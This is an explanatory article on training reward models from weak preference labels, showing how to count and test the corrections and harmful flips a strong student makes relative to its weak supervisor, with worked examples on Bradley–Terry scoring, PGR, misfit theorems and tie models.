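# Counting preference flips when strong reward models overrule weak preference labels

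## Reward models, weak labels and gold labels

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, which should be higher the more people would like the response. Companies that build AI assistants use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the assistant writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the assistant to write high-scoring responses more often. Errors in the scores therefore carry over into the assistant.

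Reward models learn from comparisons between responses. A human or automated judge, which may be less capable than the reward model, gives each comparison a weak label saying which response is better. When the judge is less capable, the reward model sometimes ranks two responses in the opposite order from their weak label. The reversal may correct a mistake by the judge or introduce a new one. To tell which, researchers need a gold label, a second label that they trust more.

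### Preference pairs

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one of which is to be judged better. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of a prompt asking for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. One response opens "Golden swimmer, circling slow" and follows the rule. The other opens "In circles bright, the goldfish glides" and breaks the rule at the first word. The label marks the first poem as the better response.

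A short script could check that label. Lambert got the second poem by giving a language model the same request without the rule, so the right answer was known in advance. Lambert also says the second poem is of lower quality, which no script can check. Most preference labels can't be checked by a script either, and two careful readers may disagree on them. Labels are also relative, since the "chosen" response only has to be better than the one it is paired with, and both may be wrong.

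Annotators often compare two responses on a graded scale, for instance five steps from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Developers usually keep only which response was preferred. Some projects collect rankings and then split them into pairs. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had contractors rank four to nine responses to each prompt. Ranking nine responses to one prompt gives 36 pairs. The team trained a reward model on these pairs and then used its scores to train the assistant.

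### The Bradley–Terry model

To build a reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with a layer that has a single output. This model scores each response separately. Write r(A) and r(B) for the two scores. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns them into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

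The logistic (or sigmoid) function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. It equals 0.5 at zero and approaches 1 for large positive numbers and 0 for large negative ones. Lambert derives the formula from a simpler one, in which each response has a positive strength s and A wins with probability s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)). Setting s = e^r and dividing top and bottom by e^(r(A)) gives the expression above.

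Suppose a reward model gives the rule-keeping goldfish poem 2.0 and the other poem 0.5. The difference between the scores, called the margin, is 1.5. Since e^(−1.5) is about 0.22, the probability that a judge prefers the first poem is 1 / 1.22, or about 0.82. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same probability. A score has no meaning by itself, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change any prediction.

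Training adjusts the model so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible. The loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the recorded choice:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The procedure minimizes the average of this quantity over all pairs. With natural logarithms, the goldfish pair has a loss of 0.20 if the first poem is labeled as preferred and 1.70 if the second is. A model that gives both poems the same score has a loss of 0.69 with either label.

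The formula is an approximation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, warns against reading it as a claim that human values are single numbers. The score reflects whatever the annotators, or another source of labels, responded to in the sampled pairs. If annotators favored long answers, the score will partly measure length.

### Hard and soft labels

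The loss above assumes a hard label, which records only the winner. A soft label is a probability, such as 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. People mostly give hard labels. A small reward model produces soft ones without extra work, because σ of its score difference is already a probability. With q for the label's probability that A is better and p for the probability from the model in training, the loss becomes:

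loss = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

This is smallest when p equals q. A model that fits soft labels perfectly therefore reproduces the judge's doubts as well as its choices.

How much the loss penalizes a model for contradicting the judge depends on whether the labels are soft or hard. Suppose a trained model gives A a probability of p = 0.4, which puts B ahead, but the judge put A ahead. If the judge's label was 0.6, the loss is only 0.08 above its minimum. If the label was 0.95, the loss is 0.70 above its minimum. Rounding both labels to a hard "A" would make the difference 0.92 in each case. Soft labels therefore add only a small penalty for reversing a judge that was nearly undecided, so a count of reversals will depend partly on which kind of label the experimenters used.

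### The weak-to-strong set-up

In the OpenAI paper *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues introduced the experiment that most of this research builds on. They were concerned with a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Nobody can test this directly yet, so they used a small model in place of the human and a large model in place of the more capable system.

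1. Researchers take a set of preference pairs with gold labels, put some aside for testing, and split the rest into two halves.
2. They train a small model on the first half, with the gold labels. This is the weak supervisor.
3. The weak supervisor scores the pairs in the second half. Its preferences are the weak labels.
4. They train a larger model on the second half, with the weak labels in place of the gold ones. This is the strong student.
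5. They train another copy of the larger model on gold labels. This is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the larger model can do with good supervision.
6. They measure how often each of the three models agrees with the gold labels on the test pairs.

The split in the first step keeps the small model from labeling pairs it trained on. Otherwise, it could partly repeat the gold labels from memory, and its labels would be more accurate than its judgment alone would make them.

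Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, ran this procedure on several public datasets. For HelpSteer3, they had 8,854 pairs for the weak supervisor, 8,854 for the student and 915 for testing. In one series, the supervisor and student were Llama models with one billion and eight billion parameters. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave the same problem to a team of AI research agents, with a supervisor of half a billion parameters and a student of four billion. They also kept separate training data for the supervisor and student.

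The usual summary of the outcome is the performance gap recovered (PGR), the student's gain over the weak supervisor divided by the ceiling's gain over it:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

In the Llama run on HelpSteer3, Le and colleagues report test accuracies of 74.03 percent for the weak supervisor, 75.74 for the student and 79.34 for the ceiling. The student gained 1.71 points out of a possible 5.31, so the PGR is 0.32. A student that matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that does worse has a negative PGR.

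Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary for general readers of the study by Wen and colleagues, describes a score of 1 as "the best performance the strong model could possibly deliver". This slightly overstates the ceiling, which is just another trained model. When Le and colleagues used Qwen models on a dataset of helpfulness comparisons from Anthropic, the weak supervisor reached 71.05 percent, the ceiling 71.31 and the student 71.50, giving a PGR of 1.73. The gap between the supervisor and the ceiling, which is the denominator of the PGR, was only 0.26 points, while their accuracies each had a standard deviation of about 0.7 points across three training runs, so the PGR is hard to interpret without the three accuracies.

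### Where gold labels come from

"Gold" describes how researchers use a label. They treat it as correct when they score the models, whatever its source.

The simplest source of preference labels is one person's choice. Lambert reproduces the screen Anthropic used to collect its early data, on which a labeler talks with a model and then picks one of two answers. Labelers make careless mistakes, but some of their errors are systematic. Lambert lists tendencies to judge a response by its opening words and to favor flattery, agreement, length and certain formatting. Ouyang and colleagues note that their labelers had not written the prompts, so a labeler could misunderstand what the user wanted.

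Other projects ask several people and combine their answers. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which documents the dataset in the Llama example, describes three to five independent annotators per pair. The procedure keeps the three scores that agree most, averages them and rounds the result, but drops the pair if those three still differ too much. Suppose positive scores favor the first response, negative scores favor the second, and four annotators give −2, 1, 1 and 2. The procedure keeps 1, 1 and 2 and records a mild preference for the first response, so the final label doesn't show that one annotator clearly preferred the second.

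That annotator may have been careless, or may have wanted something else from the answer. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined the individual annotations in two such datasets and found many pairs on which annotators preferred different responses by more than a slight margin. For those pairs, a single gold label records only which response more of those particular annotators chose, so a student that contradicts the label has not clearly made an error.

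Experts are a third source, and a better one for questions that take training to answer correctly. They do not settle matters of taste. Ouyang and colleagues cite an earlier summarization project in which the researchers agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time.

The gold label can also come from a larger model. UltraFeedback, another dataset that Le and colleagues use, takes its preferences from ratings by GPT-4. A student that moves toward these gold labels moves toward GPT-4's ratings, including any biases in them. Automatic checks, like the one for the letter g, are the most dependable source of gold labels for what they cover, but they cover little of what people want from a poem.

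The weak supervisor also picks up errors found in gold labels, because it was trained on labels of the same kind. In the Anthropic helpfulness data, the preferred response is the longer one in 59 percent of pairs, according to Le and colleagues. Some of that surely reflects fuller answers, and some may reflect a preference for length itself. If so, the weak supervisor can learn that preference in training, and the gold labels in the test set will share it. A student that ranked the shorter, better answer first would then contradict both labels and be marked wrong.

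### When the student contradicts the weak label

The training loss does not reward the student for departing from its labels. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, this simple training should produce perfect imitation of the supervisor and a PGR of zero. They still expected students to depart from imitation, because a large pretrained model may already represent what makes an answer good, and the weak labels may only need to indicate which task is wanted. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), which announced the paper, says that the student may copy its supervisor's errors or may generalize according to what the supervisor was trying to convey.

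The student also makes errors, and it can reverse a weak label that was right. The scores alone can't distinguish this from the student correcting a wrong label, because in both cases the weak supervisor scored one response higher and the student scored the other higher, perhaps by a wide margin.

When the student contradicts the weak label in the experiment, researchers can check the gold label to see whether the student corrected an error or made one, though the gold label is open to the same doubts as its source. The experiment imitates a situation in which a person supervises a task that is beyond them, and there may then be no gold label to check. Burns and colleagues acknowledge this and use gold labels for evaluation anyway.

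Overall accuracy, and the PGR computed from it, do not show which individual pairs the student corrected and which it newly got wrong. On 915 test pairs, the rise from 74.03 to 75.74 percent means the student agreed with gold on about sixteen more pairs than its supervisor did. The student could have repaired sixteen errors and made no new ones, or repaired a hundred and made eighty-four new ones.

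## Counting corrections and harmful flips

To tell repaired errors from new ones, researchers have to compare the gold label, the weak label and the student's preference on each pair. If every comparison has a winner, the weak label either matches gold or doesn't, and so does the student's preference. There are four possible outcomes:

| | Student agrees with gold | Student disagrees with gold |
|---|---|---|
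| **Weak label agrees with gold** | Correct label kept (K) | Harmful flip (H) |
| **Weak label disagrees with gold** | Correction (C) | Error kept (E) |

With only two responses, a student that contradicts a wrong label must choose the gold response, so every flip is either a correction or a harmful flip. With more options, a flip can be neither. For example, in the chess puzzles that Burns and colleagues also used in their experiment, a student can reject its supervisor's bad move and choose another bad move. Ties cause a similar problem and need their own rule.

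*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) uses "correction" more loosely, applying the term "pseudolabel correction" when a student is more accurate overall than the labels it learned from. This only requires C to be larger than H, so the student may still have flipped many correct labels.

Three rates summarize the counts:

- correction rate = C / (C + E), the share of weak-label errors that the student repairs
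- harmful-flip rate = H / (K + H), the share of correct weak labels that it spoils
- flip precision = C / (C + H), the share of flips that are corrections

The correction rate and the harmful-flip rate have different denominators, and a useful supervisor gives more right labels than wrong ones. Suppose a supervisor is right on 650 of 1,000 pairs and a student reverses a fifth of its labels at random. The student corrects 70 wrong labels and reverses 130 right ones. Both rates are 20 percent, yet the student's accuracy is six points below the supervisor's. With this supervisor, the correction rate has to be nearly twice the harmful-flip rate before the student becomes more accurate than the supervisor.

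### Working back from published figures

A paper doesn't have to print the four counts for a reader to recover C and H. The supervisor is right on K + H pairs and the student on K + C. Subtracting one from the other removes K, so with N pairs in total:

accuracy gain = student accuracy − weak accuracy = (C − H) / N

The two models disagree on the flipped pairs and no others:

disagreement rate = (C + H) / N

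Adding and subtracting these equations gives both counts:

C = N × (disagreement rate + accuracy gain) / 2

H = N × (disagreement rate − accuracy gain) / 2

Burns and colleagues measure student–supervisor agreement, the fraction of test inputs on which the two models make the same prediction. The disagreement rate is one minus this fraction.

In an invented example with 1,000 test pairs, the supervisor is right on 650, the student is right on 700, and the two agree on 850. The student is right on 50 more pairs than the supervisor and disagrees with it on 150, so there are 100 corrections (C) and 50 harmful flips (H). The supervisor made 350 errors, so the correction rate is 100 / 350, or 28.6 percent. Flip precision is 100 / 150, or 66.7 percent. If the strong ceiling is right on 750 pairs, the PGR is 50 / 100, or 0.5.

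A second student could also be right on 700 pairs but make errors that are independent of the supervisor's. It would then be right on 70 percent of the pairs the supervisor got right and 70 percent of the pairs the supervisor got wrong.

| | First student | Second student |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels kept (K) | 600 | 455 |
| Errors kept (E) | 250 | 105 |
| Corrections (C) | 100 | 245 |
| Harmful flips (H) | 50 | 195 |
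| Pairs on which student and supervisor agree | 850 | 560 |
| Correction rate | 28.6% | 70.0% |
| Harmful-flip rate | 7.7% | 30.0% |
| Flip precision | 66.7% | 55.7% |
| Accuracy gain | 5 points | 5 points |
| PGR | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The second student makes almost three times as many flips as the first for the same gain, so each of its flips is less likely to be right. Its high correction rate is equal to its own accuracy, and we would expect the same rate from any equally accurate model that ignored the supervisor.

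The second student's level of agreement is a useful baseline. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from an existing measure called error consistency, which compares observed agreement with the agreement expected from two models that err independently. For accuracies of 0.65 and 0.70, the expected agreement is 0.65 × 0.70 + 0.35 × 0.30, or 0.56. Error consistency is the excess over this figure divided by the largest possible excess:

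error consistency = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

The first student scores (0.85 − 0.56) / 0.44, or 0.66, and the second scores 0. Goel and colleagues list the plain disagreement rate ("%Flips") among older measures and object that it doesn't adjust for accuracy. Two very accurate models have little room to disagree, so a low flip count doesn't necessarily mean that one is imitating the other.

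Agreement counts K + E pairs and the student's accuracy counts K + C, so agreement is higher whenever the student has corrected fewer than half of the weak errors. The first student, for example, agrees with the weak labels on 850 pairs and is correct on 700. Burns and colleagues saw agreement fall below accuracy in a few settings after they added a training term that rewards confident predictions.

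The two formulas work only if all the figures come from the same pairs. They hold for averages over several training runs, but not for medians, which Burns and colleagues use to summarize their language tasks. They also require plain accuracy. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, computed PGR from ROC AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one. A student can improve its ROC AUC without flipping any labels. If a paper rounds both accuracies and the agreement to whole percentages, C can be off by seven pairs in 1,000.

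If a paper gives accuracies but not agreement, we can calculate only the difference between corrections and harmful flips, C − H. Le and colleagues report this difference as a percentage of the test pairs and call it "weak-to-strong raw gain". In their Llama run on HelpSteer3, the student gained about sixteen pairs, but it could have made as many as 238 corrections and 222 harmful flips.

### McNemar's test

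A student might come out ahead only because of which pairs happened to be in the test set. The standard check for two models scored on the same items is McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It sets aside the pairs on which the models agree, since both are right or both are wrong there and neither gains on the other. If the models were equally accurate in general, each remaining pair would be as likely to be a correction as a harmful flip, like a coin toss. In C + H tosses, the expected number of corrections is (C + H) / 2, with a standard deviation of √(C + H) / 2. Dividing the excess of corrections by this standard deviation gives:

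z = (C − H) / √(C + H)

For the first student, z is 50 / √150, or 4.1. Two equally accurate models would produce a difference this large less than once in 10,000 test sets. For the second student, z is 50 / √440, or 2.4, which would happen about once in 60 test sets. The same gain is more likely to occur by chance when there are more flips in both directions.

A test that treated the two accuracies as coming from separate sets of pairs would give 2.4 for both students. This is about right for the second student, because its errors are unrelated to the supervisor's. It understates the evidence for the first student, which mostly succeeds and fails on the same pairs as its supervisor, so much of the random variation from the choice of pairs cancels out.

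In the Llama run, 16 corrections and no harmful flips would give a z of 4.0, while 100 corrections and 84 harmful flips would give a z of 1.2. The accuracies alone therefore do not show whether the gain is larger than chance would produce.

With only a couple of dozen flips, it is better to calculate the coin-toss probabilities exactly. The test assumes that the pairs are independent, which is wrong when many of them share a prompt. If the pairs come from a ranking, a student that misjudges one response can get several of them wrong at once. The test also does not cover variation between training runs. It compares two trained models, and a student retrained with a different random seed could do better or worse.

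### Training pairs and held-out pairs

Researchers can count flips on the student's training pairs or on held-out test pairs. A flip on a training pair means that the student ranks the responses opposite to the weak label it was trained on. Training on that label had too little effect to override what the student had learned from other pairs or already represented.

Lang and colleagues explain why such flips might tend to be corrections. Suppose a wrongly labeled example resembles many correctly labeled ones. A student that treats similar examples alike can fit the wrong label only by getting the others wrong, so it fits the training set better by contradicting that label.

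This depends on the student. In their example, a simple rule labels a document as positive if it contains the word "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student whose only input is which words occur can put all its weight on those two words and reproduce every label, including the wrong ones. A student that uses a pretrained model's representation of the text does better than the rule. With enough passes over the same pairs, a large model can also memorize their labels one by one, and flips of both kinds then disappear from the training set.

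The strong model doesn't train on the weak labels for held-out pairs, so it can't memorize them. The supervisor labels these pairs only so that researchers can compare the two models, and a flip is a difference in judgment between them. Held-out flips are therefore a better guide than training flips to how a reward model will treat new responses, and they are the flips that the PGR reflects. EleutherAI point out that imitating a supervisor is different from overfitting to individual training examples.

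A student can start imitating its supervisor before it memorizes individual labels. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, Burns and colleagues often saw test accuracy rise and then fall before the student had gone through the training data once. It had not yet seen any example twice, so it must have been learning the supervisor's general habits. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) analyzed a similar pattern in a much simpler setting, where a small two-layer network learns from a linear one. With abundant data, the student corrects labels early in training, but they observed that training for too long can then make it worse. Flip counts are therefore hard to compare between experiments that trained students for different lengths of time.

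Flips on training pairs can be used to relabel those pairs. If most flips are corrections, the student's preferences are better training data than the supervisor's. EleutherAI tried this on text classification tasks by having students relabel their own training sets, then training fresh copies on the new labels. Two rounds of relabeling brought no consistent improvement over the original student.

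### Disagreement without gold labels

Even without gold labels, the number of flips limits how much the student's accuracy can differ from the supervisor's. If there are 150 flips in 1,000 pairs, the student's accuracy is within 15 percentage points of the supervisor's.

In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove a similar limit for models that output probabilities. They measure both error and disagreement by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The student's error can be higher or lower than the supervisor's by at most a constant times the square root of their disagreement. They note that training on weak labels reduces this disagreement, and so reduces the room for improvement.

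Pairs on which the models agree don't affect C − H, so researchers can compute it with gold labels for the flips alone. In the first example, they could check 150 pairs instead of 1,000 and learn the accuracy gain and flip precision exactly. The correction rate requires more labels because it also depends on how many errors the student kept, and those are among the pairs on which the models agree.

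Across 12 pairs of models, Goel and colleagues found that students gained more on tasks where they differed more from their supervisors. This is a pattern across whole tasks, so it doesn't identify which flips were right. It also doesn't mean that making a student disagree more would improve it, as the example of random reversals shows.

### The misfit theorem

Under some conditions, disagreement with the supervisor guarantees improvement. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, consider models that predict a number, such as a molecule's solubility, and measure error as the average squared distance from the truth. The misfit is the average squared distance between the student's predictions and the weak labels. Their theorem is:

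student error ≤ weak error − misfit

The student improves on its supervisor by at least as much as it differs from it. The theorem makes no assumption about how good the supervisor is, but it does need the following:

- The student chooses from a convex set of functions, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in the set. This holds if training adjusts only a linear last layer.
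- The true function is in that set.
- The student is the function in the set with the smallest possible misfit, over all inputs and not just a sample.

If we treat each model's predictions on all inputs as the coordinates of a point, squared error becomes squared distance. The student is then the point of the convex set nearest to the supervisor, and the truth is also in the set. If the angle at the student between the supervisor and the truth were less than 90 degrees, a small step from the student toward the truth would also move closer to the supervisor. The step would stay inside the set because the set is convex, so the student would not be the nearest point. The angle must therefore be at least 90 degrees, and by the Pythagorean theorem the squared distance from supervisor to truth is at least the sum of the squared distances from the student to each of them.

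A second version of the theorem relaxes the last two assumptions and adds error terms, which shrink as the student's representation improves and the training sample grows. On synthetic data, Charikar and colleagues found that the gain matched the misfit almost exactly. On a small dataset of molecular solubility, the error terms were clearly large. For one supervisor, the weak error minus the misfit averaged −0.89, which cannot be an upper limit on a squared error, and the student's actual error was 1.39. When they swapped the two models in the synthetic experiments, so that the better one supervised the worse one, the misfit matched the amount by which the student was worse than its supervisor.

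The theorem does not apply to counts of preference flips, even when every assumption holds. Squared error depends on how far a margin is from the true one, while a flip depends only on the margin's sign. Suppose response A is better in three pairs, each with a true margin of +1, and the supervisor's margins are +1, +1 and −5. The student cannot distinguish the pairs, so it must give all three the same margin, and the value closest to the weak labels in squared error is their average, −1.

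The supervisor's squared error is (0 + 0 + 36) / 3, or 12. The misfit is (4 + 4 + 16) / 3, or 8, and the student's error is 4. The student's error is lower by exactly the misfit, as the theorem requires. But the supervisor ranks two of the three pairs correctly and the student ranks none, so the student makes two harmful flips and no corrections. This happens because one large mistake by the supervisor outweighs its two correct labels.

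Charikar and colleagues say their results don't address classification. In their setting, where the student's set contains the true function, misfit is always "in the correct direction", but in classification the kind of disagreement may matter. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the theorem to cross-entropy, the kind of loss used to train reward models. The gain is then a reduction in that loss, and the misfit is a KL divergence. This version requires training to minimize the divergence in the opposite direction from usual. It also requires a convex set of probability functions. An ordinary linear layer followed by a sigmoid does not provide one, so Mulgund and Pabbaraju train a weighted average of many such layers.

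Even then, the result is about loss, and they write that a link between misfit and accuracy is "not theoretically guaranteed". In their experiments on text and images, larger misfit went with lower loss, but the misfit was consistently larger than the gain. They attribute much of this difference to the student being unable to represent the true function exactly. They left out the only preference dataset in OpenAI's public code for these experiments because no model seemed to do better than random guessing on it.

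*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) drops the requirements that the set be convex and contain the truth, but its inequality has an extra term that can cancel the benefit of the misfit. Calculating that term requires gold labels because one of its factors is the student's distance from the truth.

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives an example in which the student can't represent the truth. The variables u, z and v are independent, and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The supervisor predicts 2u + z + v. The student can represent u and z but not v, so it learns 2u + z, and its misfit is 1. If the truth is u/2 + v, dropping v removes something correct, and the squared error rises from the supervisor's 3.25 to 4.25. If the truth is −u/2 − v, dropping v removes a mistake, and the error falls from 11.25 to 8.25.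 The inputs, the supervisor's labels and the student's predictions are identical in both cases, so a researcher without gold labels could not tell whether the student had improved, even with unlimited data.

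## Ties, margins and confidence thresholds

The four counts assume that the gold label, the weak label and the student's preference each have a winner, but any of them can be a tie. The gold label or the weak label can be a tie when human annotators find two responses equally good. A student that grades responses in whole numbers will give some of them the same grade. In *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) asked language models to rate responses from 1 to 10 and found that the models tended to give several candidates the same rating. A reward model with a continuous score almost never produces an exact tie, but it can produce many margins close to zero.

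### Rules for counting ties

Researchers can drop tied pairs, give half credit for them, or count a tie as a third outcome.

Dropping a pair with a tied gold label makes sense in a count of corrections, because neither response is the correct final choice. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) likewise left out all 102 tie cases in RewardBench 2 because they didn't fit its evaluation. Dropping pairs that the student tied is riskier, because the student may tie mostly on hard pairs, and its accuracy on the remaining pairs would then overstate its overall accuracy.

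Half credit counts a tie as half a vote for each response. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes an earlier chatbot ranking that used this rule. Malik and colleagues use a version of it for their 1-to-10 ratings. A model scores 0.5 if it gives the correct response and one wrong response the same top rating, and 0.25 if it gives all four candidates the same rating. In Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reward Modeling*, a collection of recorded RewardBench 2 results, about 2 percent of the rows contain such fractions.

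If the gold label is a tie and the student reverses the weak label, the half-credit rule counts half a correction and half a harmful flip. If each tie is treated as a separate coin toss, the rule also counts half a flip when the supervisor and student both predict a tie, even though they gave the same answer, because two separate tosses differ half the time.

When ties are a third outcome, some changes are neither corrections nor harmful flips. A student can replace a wrong winner with a tie when the other response should have won. It can also pick a winner where the weak label was a tie, which isn't a flip because a tie doesn't favor either response. The formulas for C and H based on accuracy and agreement then stop working, because they assume that every disagreement is either a correction or a harmful flip.

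We can compare the rules by adding 100 pairs with tied gold labels to the earlier example, where the first student made 100 corrections and 50 harmful flips in 1,000 pairs. The supervisor and student each pick a winner on every tied pair, and the student reverses 30 of the weak labels.

| Rule | Corrections | Harmful flips | Neither | Flip precision | Accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop gold ties | 100 | 50 | 0 | 66.7% | 5.0 points |
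| Half credit | 115 | 65 | 0 | 63.9% | 4.5 points |
| Three outcomes | 100 | 50 | 30 | 55.6% | 4.5 points |

The student's preferences are the same in every row, yet its flip precision varies by 11 points. Dropping the gold ties and reporting the 30 flips on them separately is probably clearest.

The number of gold ties depends partly on who labels the data. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 45,900 judgments on Chinese paintings from 15 experts. The experts compared two paintings at a time and could choose either one or a tie. Their tie rates ranged from 0 to 25.7 percent. Those who called more ties agreed less with the consensus, which Zhao and colleagues interpret as a sign that too many ties hide real differences in quality. With only 15 experts, another possible explanation is that the less certain ones used ties more. Rates for text may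 differ, but one annotator's gold set could have far more ties than another's.

### Adding ties to the Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model leaves no room for ties, because the probabilities of the two responses winning add up to 1. Two old extensions of it do. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, apply both to language models. Write Δ for the margin r(A) − r(B). The Rao–Kupper model, from 1967, is:

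P(A preferred) = σ(Δ − α)

P(B preferred) = σ(−Δ − α)

P(tie) = 1 − P(A preferred) − P(B preferred)

Rao and Kupper reasoned that judges can't perceive very small differences. A judge declares a tie when the perceived difference is below the threshold α, which is zero or more. The Davidson model, from 1970, gives ties a term of their own:

P(A preferred) = e^(r(A)) / D

P(B preferred) = e^(r(B)) / D

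P(tie) = 2ν e^((r(A) + r(B)) / 2) / D

D is the sum of the three numerators, and ν (nu), which is also zero or more, sets how common ties are. Both models reduce to Bradley–Terry when their extra parameter is zero. In both, a tie becomes less likely as the margin grows.

Chen and colleagues set the parameters so that two equally good responses tie half the time, which requires α = log 3, or about 1.10, and ν = 1. For the two goldfish poems, which had a margin of 1.5, the models then give:

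| Model | A preferred | Tie | B preferred | A's share when there is a winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 0.82 | – | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Rao–Kupper | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.90 |
| Davidson | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.82 |

The last column shows what happens if developers drop ties before training. Davidson designed his model to keep the ratio of A's wins to B's wins the same as in Bradley–Terry, so the remaining pairs still imply a margin of 1.5, whereas under Rao–Kupper they imply 2.16. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) also states that the pairs with a winner follow the ordinary logistic formula only in Davidson's model.

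Many datasets instead make annotators pick a winner every time. In *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) work out the effect, assuming that people follow the Rao–Kupper model and toss a coin when they see a tie. On average, the coin toss gives each response half credit, which shrinks the margins that a reward model learns. With α = log 3, the goldfish margin falls from 1.5 to 1.18, no margin shrinks by more than 0.51, and none changes sign. Forced choices therefore wouldn't reverse any preferences with unlimited data, but with limited data a reward model is more likely to get the sign of a smaller margin wrong. The result doesn't hold if annotators settle ties in some other way, such as by picking the longer response.

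*The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley–Terry model*, a statistics paper, similarly says that half credit can work well for estimating strengths but not for estimating probabilities.

It's not clear that the more elaborate models of ties are worth the added complexity. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) found that Davidson's model fitted its data clearly worse than giving each side half a win, dropping ties, or giving each side a full win. Zhao and colleagues scored their paintings with both Davidson's model and the Elo system from chess, using half credit for ties in Elo. After they anchored both sets of scores to paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on, the two methods gave the same result for 98.5 percent of pairs.

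Chen and colleagues studied ties in training with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains an assistant on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In translation and summarization, adding nearly tied pairs with a forced winner made ordinary DPO perform worse, but adding them as ties under either extended model avoided the decline.

A tie model can also turn a student's margin into a win, tie or loss by picking the most probable outcome. With the settings above, the Rao–Kupper model gives a tie when the margin is below 0.85, and the Davidson model gives one when it is below 1.39. A margin of 1 is therefore a win under Rao–Kupper but a tie under Davidson.

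### The Ties subset of RewardBench 2

Most RewardBench 2 prompts have one correct response and three incorrect ones. The Ties subset has 102 prompts with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score all seven colors similarly and above any wrong answer.

The score for this subset combines two tests. The first checks whether every correct answer scores above every incorrect one, and the second checks whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gap between the highest and lowest correct ones. Suppose red and green are correct and brown is incorrect. A reward model that gives red 3.0, green 2.6 and brown 1.0 passes both tests. If it gives green 1.2 instead, the order is still right, but it fails the second test because the gap between red and green (1.8) is larger than the gap between green and brown (0.2). An assistant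 trained on those scores would gain more from switching green to red than from switching brown to green.

The seven colors make 21 pairs in which neither answer is better. If a student flips its supervisor's preference on one of these pairs, the flip is neither a correction nor an error. A small margin is the best evidence that the student treats the two answers as equal.

Of the leading models Malik and colleagues list, the one with the highest overall average (84.1) scored 81.2 on Ties, while another with an average of 80.5 scored 90.6. Training data made a large difference. A seven-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 62.4 after training on one collection of preferences, 56.0 after another and 87.6 after both.

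### When a flip is almost no change

Suppose the gold label is A, the supervisor gives A a probability of 0.51, and the student gives it 0.49. This is a harmful flip, and it counts as much as a fall from 0.90 to 0.10. Graded measures, such as log loss and the Brier score, use the size of the change, and lower is better for both. Log loss is the reward model's training loss measured against gold labels. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability for A and the outcome, which is 1 if A is the gold response and 0 if B is.

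| Supervisor's probability for the gold response | Student's probability | Flip | Change in log loss | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.49 | Harmful | +0.04 | +0.02 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | Harmful | +2.20 | +0.80 |
| 0.55 | 0.95 | None | −0.55 | −0.20 |

Log loss has no upper limit, so a few very confident mistakes can dominate the average. The Brier score for a pair can't exceed 1. It also handles gold ties easily, because with a tie scored as an outcome of 0.5, moving the predicted probability from 0.51 to 0.49 doesn't change the score.

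The last row shows why a graded measure can't replace the count. A student can lower its average loss by becoming more confident in preferences it shares with its supervisor, without correcting any labels.

### Calibrating the margins

These measures need probabilities, but raw margins don't reliably indicate them. If a developer doubles all of a model's scores, its preferences stay the same, but a margin of 1.5 becomes 3.0 and the formula gives 0.95 instead of 0.82. Malik and colleagues point out that score ranges differ widely between reward models, so they converted scores to ranks before comparing models. A margin of 3 from one model may be weaker evidence than a margin of 1 from another.

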